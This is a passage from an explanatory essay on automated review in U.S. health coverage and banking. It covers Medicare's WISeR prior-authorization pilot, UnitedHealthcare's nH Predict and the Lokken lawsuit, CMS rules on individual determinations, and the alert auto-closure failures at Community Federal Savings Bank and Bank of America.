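These safeguards would probably stop a company from refusing everything, since it would have too many resubmissions to handle, but they are weaker for doubtful requests. If handling a resubmission costs the company $30, refusing a doubtful $1,000 request is profitable on average unless doctors overturn about 88% of such refusals. Few payers see doctors persist that often, given how seldom patients and doctors appeal denials in Medicare Advantage. The quality multiplier adds little protection, because it ranges only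 from 90% to 100%. A company that fell from the best quality band to the worst could make up the loss with about 11% more refusals that stand.

### The first months

Much of the evidence about the launch comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 for its records on WISeR. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more on 27 October, the latter in Cohen and Guariglia (2026), *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The October pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson described these letters for Newsweek in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. AASM, an association of sleep physicians, cites approval rates for Texas from a Washington Post analysis. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its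 Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, a critical account from mid-2026, covers CMS's action in Washington. The partial list of companies in ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* places Cohere Health in Texas.

| State | Company | What happened in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS wrote on 27 February that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Hanson |
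| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The online portal missed its 5 January opening and an extended deadline of 5 February; CMS demanded a corrective action plan | Hanson |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | A radiologist reported waits of six to eight weeks for payments due in 15 days | CBS News |
| Texas | Cohere Health | The approval rate was 62% at first and 84% after human review | AASM |
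| Washington | Virtix Health | The company refused more requests than it approved in the first three months; CMS later ordered a corrective action plan over slow decisions | EFF; HEALTH CARE un-covered |

The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. CMS had announced WISeR only about six months before the launch. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter described its problems as technical and said they had not affected clinical review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

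The delays were longest for some of the patients in the most discomfort. One request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. Hospitals in Washington reported that approvals that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. The office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes WISeR, released the hospitals' figures in April. The hospitals lose income when approvals stall, and the data come from just three hospital systems with 16 locations, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. But CMS's own letters describe backlogs in other states, so there is little doubt that the delays are real, though their average length is in doubt.

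Refusal rates are harder to interpret. The Texas figures may mean that software alone approved 62% of requests and clinicians approved another 22%. That would leave 16% refused, twice the 8% implied by the 92% Medicare Advantage approval rate that AASM quotes for comparison. One would expect a higher rate here because CMS picked treatments it suspected were overused, while the Medicare Advantage figure isn't limited to such treatments. This doesn't explain why Virtix refused more than half of its requests, since the Texas company reviewed much the same treatments. EFF also found that two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in three months, though that total may count some patients more than once because doctors can resubmit without limit.

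### What the JAMA study measured

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first research on WISeR's effects, a letter in JAMA, on 26 October 2026. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. If injections fell by 5% in the rest of the country and by 20% in the WISeR states, they would attribute the extra 15 points to whatever happened only in the WISeR states. This design removes national trends even if the states differed at the start, but it assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without WISeR.

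The researchers used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the two years before the launch with the first six months of 2026. Epidural injections fell by 109.6 encounters a month relative to other states, a drop of 15.0%, HealthDay (2026) reports. The other covered services fell by 56.3 encounters a month, or 19.5%. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded the research.

Some other procedures that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did showed no real fall, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. This makes the result more convincing, because a local shortage of pain doctors, for example, would probably have reduced those procedures too. Travel may distort the comparison, though it would take many traveling patients to produce a 15% gap. An Oklahoma cattle farmer told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for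 his injections, and every patient who does so lowers the count in a WISeR state and raises it in a comparison state.

The gap in injections narrowed from about 21% in January to March to about 9% in April to June. For the other services it barely narrowed, from 21% to 18%. Clinics may have learned what the companies wanted to see, and the companies may have cleared their backlogs. Some patients who waited through the winter may also have had their injection in the spring, which would mean that part of the first drop was delayed care rather than lost care.

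Neprash and Barnett counted treatments, so they cannot say whether the missing ones were needed. The count falls whether a patient avoids a useless injection or goes without one that would have relieved pain. It also falls when a doctor decides the paperwork isn't worth it and never submits a request, so even a perfect audit of refusals would miss some of the effect. To judge need, independent clinicians would have to read the records of patients who went without treatment, including those whose doctors never asked for approval, and researchers would have to track what happened to those patients afterwards. A New Jersey physician told KFF Health News that one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval for a back procedure arrived. If this happened often, hospital costs would offset some of the saving.

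The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, because all six states acquired the approval requirement, the technology companies and the payment formula in the same month. Data from Ohio could partly separate the two. If Innovaccer did approve everything automatically at first, refusals there must have been rare, and any fall in treatments would have come from the requirement to ask and the wait that followed. Ohio doctors did report long waits in March, some of them for the tracking number that confirms an approval. A separate estimate for Ohio in those months would therefore be more informative about AI's role than the six-state average.

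### The case for WISeR and the case against

CMS is responding to a real problem. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The health department's inspector general warned in September 2025 that spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Medicare's payment advisers have flagged kyphoplasty, an operation on fractured vertebrae, as overused. Ordinary checks catch little of this spending. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that contractors manually reviewed less than 1% of claims, and its WISeR decision, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), repeats that figure. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said WISeR's purpose was to protect patients from care that an "unscrupulous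 doctor wants to use on you".

Prior authorization is poorly suited to controlling spending on skin substitutes, even though they are the most striking example in CMS's favour. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that they account for the vast majority of spending on WISeR services and that the growth in spending came largely from rising prices. A reviewer can refuse a skin substitute but cannot lower its price. CMS has separately standardised what it pays for these products nationwide, which addresses the price directly and requires nothing of the patient. WISeR could still stop claims for wounds that didn't need the product.

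The companies say their software mainly speeds up approvals. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, told KFF Health News that doctors get immediate approval in 88% of cases where the clinical data support it. That figure excludes requests in which the software failed to find the supporting data, which are the ones doctors complain about. A Tulsa radiologist documented four times that a patient had no numbness and still received a refusal that cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the mid-back.

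Doctors suspect AI in such cases, but Friese said he had not heard of any hallucinations, and a hurried person can also misread a file. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have confirmed both refusals, so the clinician either did not open the record or missed the relevant information in it. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect more such failures because of automation bias and heavy workloads.

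### Is the pay to blame, or the software?

A supporter of automation could accept most of these complaints but blame the way the reviewers are paid. They could argue that a company that earns money by refusing requests would refuse too many even if its reviewers used paper files, and that the same software might do no harm if a neutral reviewer used it. Medicare's regional contractors are such reviewers. They already run prior authorization for a short list of services, including some hospital outpatient procedures, and GAO notes that CMS pays them based on what the reviews cost.

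Pay explains only part of the companies' behavior, since six companies with the same formula should otherwise have acted more alike. Virtix refused most requests, while Innovaccer planned to approve all of them and so earn nothing from them. Many of the documented failures were also unprofitable, because companies earn no fee for a decision letter they don't send, and lateness lowers their quality scores. Haste and unfinished software explain the broken portals and missing letters better than greed does.

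The incentive probably does more damage through the way a company handles its software's mistakes. A wrongful approval costs the company a fee, so it has a reason to find the error quickly, whereas a wrongful refusal earns a fee unless a doctor challenges it. If engineers fix the expensive errors first, the software will drift towards refusal even if nobody intends harm. The company also has a financial reason to limit clinicians' time on doubtful files, since a longer look costs money and can only reduce the number of refusals. The payment formula would be risky with human reviewers alone, but automation adds to the risk because software applies a mistake to every similar file until someone corrects it.

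Private insurers also save money when they refuse care. But unlike a WISeR company, an insurer usually has to pay if the patient gets worse and ends up in hospital, and can lose members to a competitor.

CMS could test whether pay affects refusals by keeping the same software and clinicians but varying how it pays the companies. It could pay a fixed amount per patient for some randomly chosen treatments and 25% of the avoided spending for the rest. If the fixed payment led to fewer refusals without more unnecessary care, the percentage payment would be the cause of the extra refusals. A company paid a fixed amount could profit by approving every request without reading it, so CMS would also need to audit approvals.

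### When review becomes cheap

Even if reviewers earn nothing extra by refusing, automation can make more treatments worth reviewing. A payer gains from reviewing a treatment if the average saving per request is larger than the cost of the review. Suppose reviewers would refuse 5% of requests for a $600 treatment, saving an average of $30 per request. If a nurse's review costs $50, the payer won't review the treatment. If software cuts the cost to $5, the payer gains an average of $25 per request and has good reason to start reviewing it.

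The payer's calculation leaves out what everyone else spends. If the clinic needs $40 of staff time to prepare each request, payer and clinic together lose $15 per request, even if all the refused treatments were useless. Patients lose time too. The Oklahoma farmer drove ten hours to get an injection that used to require a five-hour drive. Medicare also has to pay its contractors for the additional appeals, an expense CMS says it has taken into account.

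This form of over-automation is easy to miss if one looks only at who makes each decision. Even if the software were accurate and a competent clinician confirmed every refusal, the system might still review far too many treatments. The high cost of human review used to limit prior authorization, somewhat arbitrarily, to cases where the payer expected a large saving. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, points out that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to scale back prior authorization.

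Automated review could also lighten the burden if it answered at once, using records the clinic already holds, and exempted reliable doctors. WISeR includes a version of this exemption for doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved. The first exemptions are due in July 2026. The companies may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. But they have little financial reason to welcome exemptions, because they earn no fee on prior authorization requests from exempt doctors. They also control the approval rate on which the exemption depends. In Texas, the average request had an 84% chance of approval even after human review, so a typical doctor there might well fall short of 90%. CMS could remove this conflict by reviewing a sample of files itself and basing exemptions on the results.

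### Congress and the plans for expansion

In its June 2025 planning document for WISeR, CMS listed services it might add in later years, including air ambulance transport, cancer treatment, MRI scans and some medications, and acknowledged that reviewers would have to handle some of these urgently. Waiting three days for a back injection is unpleasant, but even the two-day limit for urgent requests would be too long for an air ambulance. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS innovation centre, said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering changes to the list. Neprash says the agency is now weighing whether to continue or expand the programme, and TechTarget reported in November that CMS still plans to expand it.

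Congress has come close to stopping WISeR. On 12 May, GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO found that it imposed new requirements on doctors and substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients. GAO did not judge whether WISeR is good policy, but its finding made a repeal vote possible. In July the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up the repeal resolution.

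The House has been less partisan. Its Republican-majority Appropriations Committee voted on 9 June to bar federal spending on WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could include the ban. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

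If the programme survives, Congress will need better evidence than it has now. Senator Maria Cantwell's office has asked for public figures on refusals and on the companies' earnings, and for a written analysis before any expansion. Congress could compare the results with the Medicare actuary's estimates of WISeR's potential impact, which are among the records EFF obtained. CMS would have to collect little extra data to publish the figures, because it already needs to know which refusals stood and what each was worth to calculate the companies' fees.

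## Judging one patient or predicting from many

WISeR's critics and defenders disagree about whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. A reviewer can settle that for one patient by making an individual determination, which means applying the coverage criteria to the facts of her case at the time of the decision. Software can instead forecast her needs from what happened to similar patients. The forecast may use the same medical records, but it doesn't determine whether she meets the criteria.

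The difference matters most in care after a hospital stay. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility, where people recover from an illness or operation, only if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. An individual determination establishes whether a patient meets those conditions today. A forecast might be that people of her age with the same fracture usually stay for 17 days, but a reviewer can't tell from that whether she can climb the stairs to her bedroom yet.

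### An accurate average

Suppose ten patients enter a facility after breaking a hip and need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18, 22, 27 and 35 days of care. The average is 16.6 days. A manager who plans beds and staff on that figure will provide the right total, 166 days, but none of the ten patients needs 16 or 17 days. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, the six who have already gone home are unaffected, while the other four lose 34 days of care between them, about a fifth of the group's total.

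Retraining the software can also make the error worse. The cut-off lowers the average paid stay to 13.2 days. If engineers later train the software on those stays, it will forecast 13 days for the next group, even though the patients are no healthier.

### What nH Predict does

The best-known dispute over such forecasts concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers. naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest, in July 2019, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought naviHealth in May 2020. The tool compares a new patient with about six million others in its database, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates of how much function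 the patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, her risk of returning to hospital, how long she will stay and where similar patients went afterwards.

According to the company, about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals, follow patients already in a facility. They use the forecast to prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging home care, and to help choose the dates on which they will review whether the stay is still necessary, though the final choice of dates is theirs. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, may deny coverage, and the company states that they do so without relying on nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesman had already told Medical Xpress (2023) that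 the predicted lengths of stay were "estimates only".

Critics describe a much stricter system. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Patients suing the company also allege that employees had to follow the tool's "rigid criteria" or lose their jobs. No court has ruled on either claim.

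One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the alleged target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Even then it would be very tight, because chance alone would typically move the average for a hundred patients about 5% above or below an accurate forecast, if their needs varied as much as those of the ten in the example. A more detailed forecast would reduce that variation, but staff whose averages came within 1% month after month would probably be adjusting stays to match the forecast.

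Such a target could affect when patients lose coverage even if physicians made every denial. A coordinator can't deny coverage, but she starts a denial by referring the case, and she has some choice about when to refer it. The company's claim that only physicians refused care and the patients' claim that the forecast determined when they lost it may therefore both be true.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) includes a projection, based on "similar patients", that a patient admitted on 3 June 2019 would need 16.6 days. The patient's attorney says naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. UnitedHealthcare says it was not yet using the tool, so the patient presumably had another insurer. It is hard to tell from this case alone whether the forecast served as a cut-off or only set the date of a review at which a physician honestly found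 that the patient no longer qualified. Knowing what share of such reviews ended with more days would help to distinguish the two. In the ten-patient example, everyone still in the facility on day 17 needs longer, so honest reviews on that day would extend every stay.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and others brought a class action against UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth.

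The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict in place of physicians and overrode the doctors treating them. They say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because over 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, although that figure excludes patients who never appealed. They also allege that patients who won an appeal were promptly denied again, and that the company paid the few claims that got far enough for a final ruling.

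In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim had to treat these allegations as true when deciding which claims could go ahead. Medicare patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim waived the requirement because the alleged cycle of denials made appealing futile, and because paying benefits later could not repair the harm to patients who had gone without care.

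He then dismissed five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair practices under state statutes. The federal Medicare Act displaces state law on matters it regulates, including how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage. The two surviving claims allege that the company broke its contracts with patients and breached the duty of honest dealing implied in contracts. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can check whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare's rules.

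This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. The court has to establish who or what really made the decisions, which no regulator has done in public. It will not decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation or whether relying on a forecast is reasonable. Another insurer could probably avoid a similar claim by leaving the promise out of its documents.

In March, the Minnesota court's *Order* (2026) granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for seven categories of records. UnitedHealth must produce documents on whether the designers meant nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, what savings the company expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool. It must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, which should show whether the 1% target existed.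 It can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs will have to rely largely on the company's own analyses to learn how accurate the forecasts were. UnitedHealth had objected to one request's premise that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left the question of whether it does for a later stage.

On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The amendment adds a "filed-rate" defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Companies use this defence to argue that a court may not award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. By then the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar class action.

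### What the Senate figures show about cause

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. MACPAC cites these figures from the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee, who reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

The rise was specific to post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, while its rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. 2022 was also the first full year in which naviHealth managed the skilled nursing requests, which suggests that naviHealth's management may have contributed. The staff also found direct evidence that automation could increase denials. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for manual review. According to minutes of an internal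 meeting, requests were handled faster, and denials rose because the original review had missed evidence against approval. But this was a different tool from nH Predict, clinicians still made the denials, and some of the additional denials may have been correct.

There are reasons to doubt that nH Predict caused the doubling. The percentages count initial refusals to let patients enter a facility, but Lokken lost coverage during his stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use the tool. The court accepted that statement in the dispute over documents because the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it.

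More recent figures also suggest that nH Predict was not driving refusals. UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used the tool for admission requests since May 2023. If it had been driving refusals, the rate for skilled nursing facilities would be expected to fall afterwards, but it was 12.9% in June 2024, slightly above the 2022 level. These figures come from a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), who drew on reports by the health department's inspector general. In the same month UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. These comparisons depend on the company's own account of where and when it used the tool, and one month is a small sample. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine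 optimal" placement, though UnitedHealthcare told subcommittee staff that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

Denials can also rise for more ordinary reasons. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it held training sessions that stressed the cost of this care and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The staff could not establish how much Humana used predictive technology.

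A general effort to spend less on post-acute care would explain UnitedHealthcare's figures better than nH Predict alone, and naviHealth's staff and software may well have been part of such an effort. The Minnesota court's discovery order overstates the evidence when it cites the Senate report for a doubling of denials after UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict in 2019. The report documents a rise in denials while the company was introducing several kinds of automation, and calls the pattern troubling whether software or people caused it.

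### A prediction alone cannot end coverage

Since January 2024, a federal regulation has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a CMS memo to insurers, applies this rule to software. An algorithm may assist with a decision, but it breaks the rule if it determines coverage from a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history", the doctors' recommendations or the clinical notes.

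In the memo's example, an insurer may predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage on that prediction alone. The patient must no longer qualify for the care when coverage ends, and the insurer can establish this only by re-assessing her condition before it sends the termination notice. CMS also bars insurers from using AI to shift their coverage criteria over time or to apply criteria they have not published.

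Insurers can evade the word "alone" in the same way as "sole basis" in state laws. The duty to re-assess is harder to evade because it requires evidence that did not exist when the software made its forecast. If the file contains no observation from the days before the notice, the insurer has not complied, no matter who signed the denial. However, CMS does not specify how recent the evidence must be or whether a reviewer can rely on the facility's notes without speaking to anyone there.

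CMS later proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI but dropped them in April 2025, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Wall Street and Industry React Favorably to CMS Medicare Advantage Rate Increase*. The American Society of Hematology says CMS promised to keep considering the subject. Dropping the proposal left in place the existing duty to judge each patient individually.

California and Maryland similarly require an insurer's tool to use the patient's own clinical information in the private plans they regulate. Taken literally, this is weaker than the federal rule. A tool like nH Predict needs information about the patient to find similar people, so it could meet the requirement and still produce only a forecast. California closes much of this gap by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Neither law is likely to help someone in Lokken's position, because the Medicare Act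 overrides state rules on how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage.

### Doctors reason from groups too

A defender of forecasting can object that all medical judgment relies on evidence from groups of patients. A physician who expects a frail patient to need three weeks of therapy is drawing on earlier patients, and the trials behind her treatment measured averages. Software can draw on six million cases, far more than any doctor will see, and it retains the unusual ones. It seems odd to object to software using group evidence if we accept it when doctors do.

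This is a good argument against banning forecasts, but it doesn't justify using one made at admission to end care on day 17. By then the insurer knows that the patient is still in the facility and, if someone has checked, that she still needs daily care. In the ten-patient example, patients who still need care on day 17 need an average of 25.5 days in total. The same data that gave a forecast of 16.6 days at admission now give a forecast of another eight or nine. A competent doctor makes this adjustment without thinking about it, and software could make it too if someone entered the new facts.

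Forecasts may predict the length of a recovery better than people do, which would be a reason to show them to reviewers. But when coverage is about to end, the insurer has to decide whether the patient needs daily skilled care now, and a therapist can learn much of this by watching the patient walk. The length of past stays is also an imperfect measure of need, because people leave when the insurer stops paying or when a relative can take time off work to care for them, as well as when they have recovered.

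To judge a patient individually, a reviewer has to find out the patient's present condition, compare it with the coverage criteria, and be free to reach a result the forecast did not predict. The alleged 1% target would have taken away that freedom even from a conscientious reviewer. If the average stay had to match the forecast, she would in effect be dividing a fixed number of days among her patients, and an extra week for one would have to come out of the others' stays.

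An auditor could check whether reviewers judged patients individually by comparing patients who had the same forecast. Suppose the tool projected a 17-day stay for each of fifty people, some of whom recovered quickly while others developed infections. If coverage ended around day 17 for nearly everyone still there, the reviewers were probably not judging individuals, even if they had read many notes.

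### Could a language model judge the individual?

Software that makes forecasts like nH Predict's has to reduce a patient to characteristics it can match with other people's. A language model can read the whole file, including a therapist's remark that the patient's husband cannot lift her and a nurse's note about an infection on day 12. It can compare these facts with each coverage criterion and cite the record that supports each answer. This is much closer to an individual determination than an estimated length of stay is. The model's training on text about other people does not disqualify it, since doctors also rely on what they learned from earlier patients.

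It is harder to know whether the model's answer depends on the facts it cites. An insurer can test this by changing one decisive detail in a finished file, such as whether the patient can get out of bed unaided. The recommendation should change, but it should stay the same if only the name of the facility is changed. If a model recommends the same discharge date with and without an infection in the file, it is still basing its answer on the type of case, even if its explanation mentions the infection. This test is easier to run on software than on a physician, who would remember the first version of the file.

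What the insurer tells the model to look for also matters. UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test produced more denials because reviewers found evidence against approval that they had previously missed. A model told to find such evidence will find more of it in a 300-page file than a hurried nurse would, but it may overlook equally good evidence for approval unless the insurer makes it search for both.

Even a perfect reading of the file cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. If no one has tested the patient's walking since Monday, the file will not show whether she can manage at home on Friday. An AI agent could notice the gap and request a new assessment, but a nurse or therapist would have to carry it out. Someone also has to judge whether care at home is practical when the only other person there is her frail husband. A model could propose an answer, but Medicare Advantage rules leave any denial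 to a person with medical expertise, who may need to phone the husband before deciding.

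## Closing money-laundering alerts without a person

Insurers keep clinicians in charge of refusals, but for a bank checking for money laundering, the more dangerous mistake is dismissing an alert that deserved an investigation. Few patients appeal a denial, but nobody appeals a dismissed alert, because the launderer has no reason to complain and neither his victims nor the police know that the bank had a warning.

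In auto-closure, software dismisses an alert without a person looking at it. The bank usually discovers a wrong closure only if the same customer sets off another alert, an outsider such as the police asks about the customer, or the bank rechecks closed alerts. Escalating an innocent customer's alert wastes an analyst's time and may eventually lead the bank to close the customer's account. But an analyst examines that alert before anything happens to the customer, so the analyst has at least one chance to correct the mistake.

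### One wrong closure in 900

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises 100,000 alerts in a year, and 5% of them are truly suspicious. A second program sorts the alerts, closes 90,000, and passes the rest to analysts. It wrongly closes 2% of the suspicious alerts.

| | Suspicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by software | 100 | 89,900 | 90,000 |
| Passed to analysts | 4,900 | 5,100 | 10,000 |
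| All alerts | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 90,000 closures, 100 are wrong, or about 0.11%. The bank's managers can truthfully tell their board that 99.9% of closures are correct, even though the bank has closed 100 cases it should have reported to the authorities.

The share of correct closures is high mainly because nearly all alerts are innocent. A program that closed 90,000 alerts at random would be right 95% of the time and would dismiss 4,500 suspicious ones. The share of suspicious alerts that the software dismisses, here 2%, is more useful but much harder to measure. Someone has to find the suspicious alerts among the closed ones, and reviewers who check closed files at random find about one in every 900.

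Whether 100 missed cases are too many depends partly on how well people would have done. If analysts read all 100,000 alerts and overlooked 4% of the suspicious ones, they would miss 200, so the software would be the better choice by that measure.

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, however. A launderer usually moves money more than once. If three analysts each see one of his alerts and each has an independent 2% chance of missing it, the chance that all three miss is 8 in a million. A program that dismissed the first alert because of a gap in its rules will probably dismiss the second and third for the same reason. Real analysts are less independent, because they can see that a colleague closed the earlier alert. Still, a launderer who finds a type of payment that never leads to an investigation can keep using it until someone changes the software.

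The error rate also holds only for the kind of customers the bank had when it tested the program. Suppose the bank takes on a payments company, which brings 10,000 more alerts, 1,000 of them suspicious. The program, designed around shops and salaries, closes 9,000 of these alerts, including 200 of the suspicious ones. The bank now misses 300 cases a year instead of 100, but the share of correct closures falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

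### The order against Community Federal Savings Bank

Something similar seems to have happened at Community Federal Savings Bank (CFSB) in Woodhaven, New York. CFSB is a sponsor bank, which gives other financial companies access to the banking system. Its partners include Wise and Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. In a *Consent Order* of 24 April 2026, its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that CFSB had greatly expanded its payment processing since 2020, including payments involving foreign financial institutions, without building controls to match. CFSB had not adjusted its alert thresholds for this riskier business.

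CFSB also used an automated system to triage the alerts. The OCC found faults in the system's "logic, data, and methodology", which led it to dismiss alerts that deserved a closer look. The system "auto-closed a very high percentage" of the alerts it received. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC (2026) announced the order in May and listed a breach of the rule on reporting suspicious activity among the violations.

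The OCC found that CFSB's system closed alerts it should have escalated, but doesn't specify how many, or whether the system used fixed rules or a trained model. The "very high percentage" of alerts closed is weaker evidence of a problem. The OCC gives no figure, and if 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives, as the industry estimates, even a perfect triage system would close about that many.

The order partly explains why nobody at the bank fixed this. CFSB's internal auditor had left high-risk areas out of the audit and failed to identify the weaknesses, and the compliance department was understaffed. The bank also didn't understand what some of its customers did or why they were moving money. Better triage software would not have solved that problem. A $400,000 transfer to Turkey is routine for a textile importer but odd for a dentist, and neither a program nor an analyst can judge the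 alert properly without knowing which of them sent it.

The OCC told CFSB to set thresholds that fit its risks, to consider what it knows about the customer when it resolves an alert, and to check that its monitoring still works whenever it starts a new line of business. The OCC did not forbid auto-closure or require a person to read every alert. CFSB must also hire an independent consultant to review the bank's past activity and identify any suspicious activity reports (SARs) it should have filed. If the bank rejects a recommendation, the consultant must list the case and the bank's reasons in its written report.

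Such a search is the closest thing to an appeal against a wrong closure. It can produce the missing report, but by then it may be too late to recover the money. The order imposed no fine, though the OCC reserved the right to seek one if the bank fails to correct the violations. A spokesperson told American Banker that the corrections were "well underway".

### Bank of America's 20 points

A much larger case followed on 13 October 2026, when three parts of the US Treasury announced penalties against Bank of America. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the bureau that receives SARs, assessed $1.2 billion. The OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards that total, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, settled separately for $11.6 million. Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully violated the Bank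 Secrecy Act between January 2018 and July 2025.

*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes the systems at fault as software that followed fixed rules the bank had programmed, and says it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. No language model dismissed these alerts, so the case is evidence about how a bank manages automation, and only indirectly about AI agents.

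Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes the main system, Event Processor. The system assigned points to each alert, grouped alerts by customer, and generally opened a case for investigators only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Usually nobody reviewed the alerts in groups that fell short, which had the same effect as closing them automatically, even if the bank didn't think of it that way.

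The figure of 20 came from "stakeholder judgment" rather than from data. Some high-risk factors scored only one point, so a customer with only one-point alerts would have needed 20 of them in just over a year before an investigator reviewed the case. According to Crowley and Priamursky, the bank also set some risk factors to zero for certain exempt customers, so those alerts added nothing to their scores. These factors covered cash machines and structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit.

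A well-placed threshold leaves out cases that are barely worth an investigator's time. When the bank tested groups of alerts that scored just under 20 points, 38% to 45% of the groups led to a SAR. Those would normally be excellent leads in an industry where only 5% to 10% of alerts are worth pursuing, though the comparison is rough because each group combined several alerts.

Bank of America had known about the problem for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a related case against the bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, which relied on the same system. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that internal analyses had shown reportable cases below the threshold since at least April 2020, but the threshold stayed at 20 until December 2023. In 2021 the bank adjusted its risk weights, but the net effect was to lower them, and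 it presented the change as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. In 2023 its head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat a test that had gone badly, and the second version's conclusion was that the system was "working as intended".

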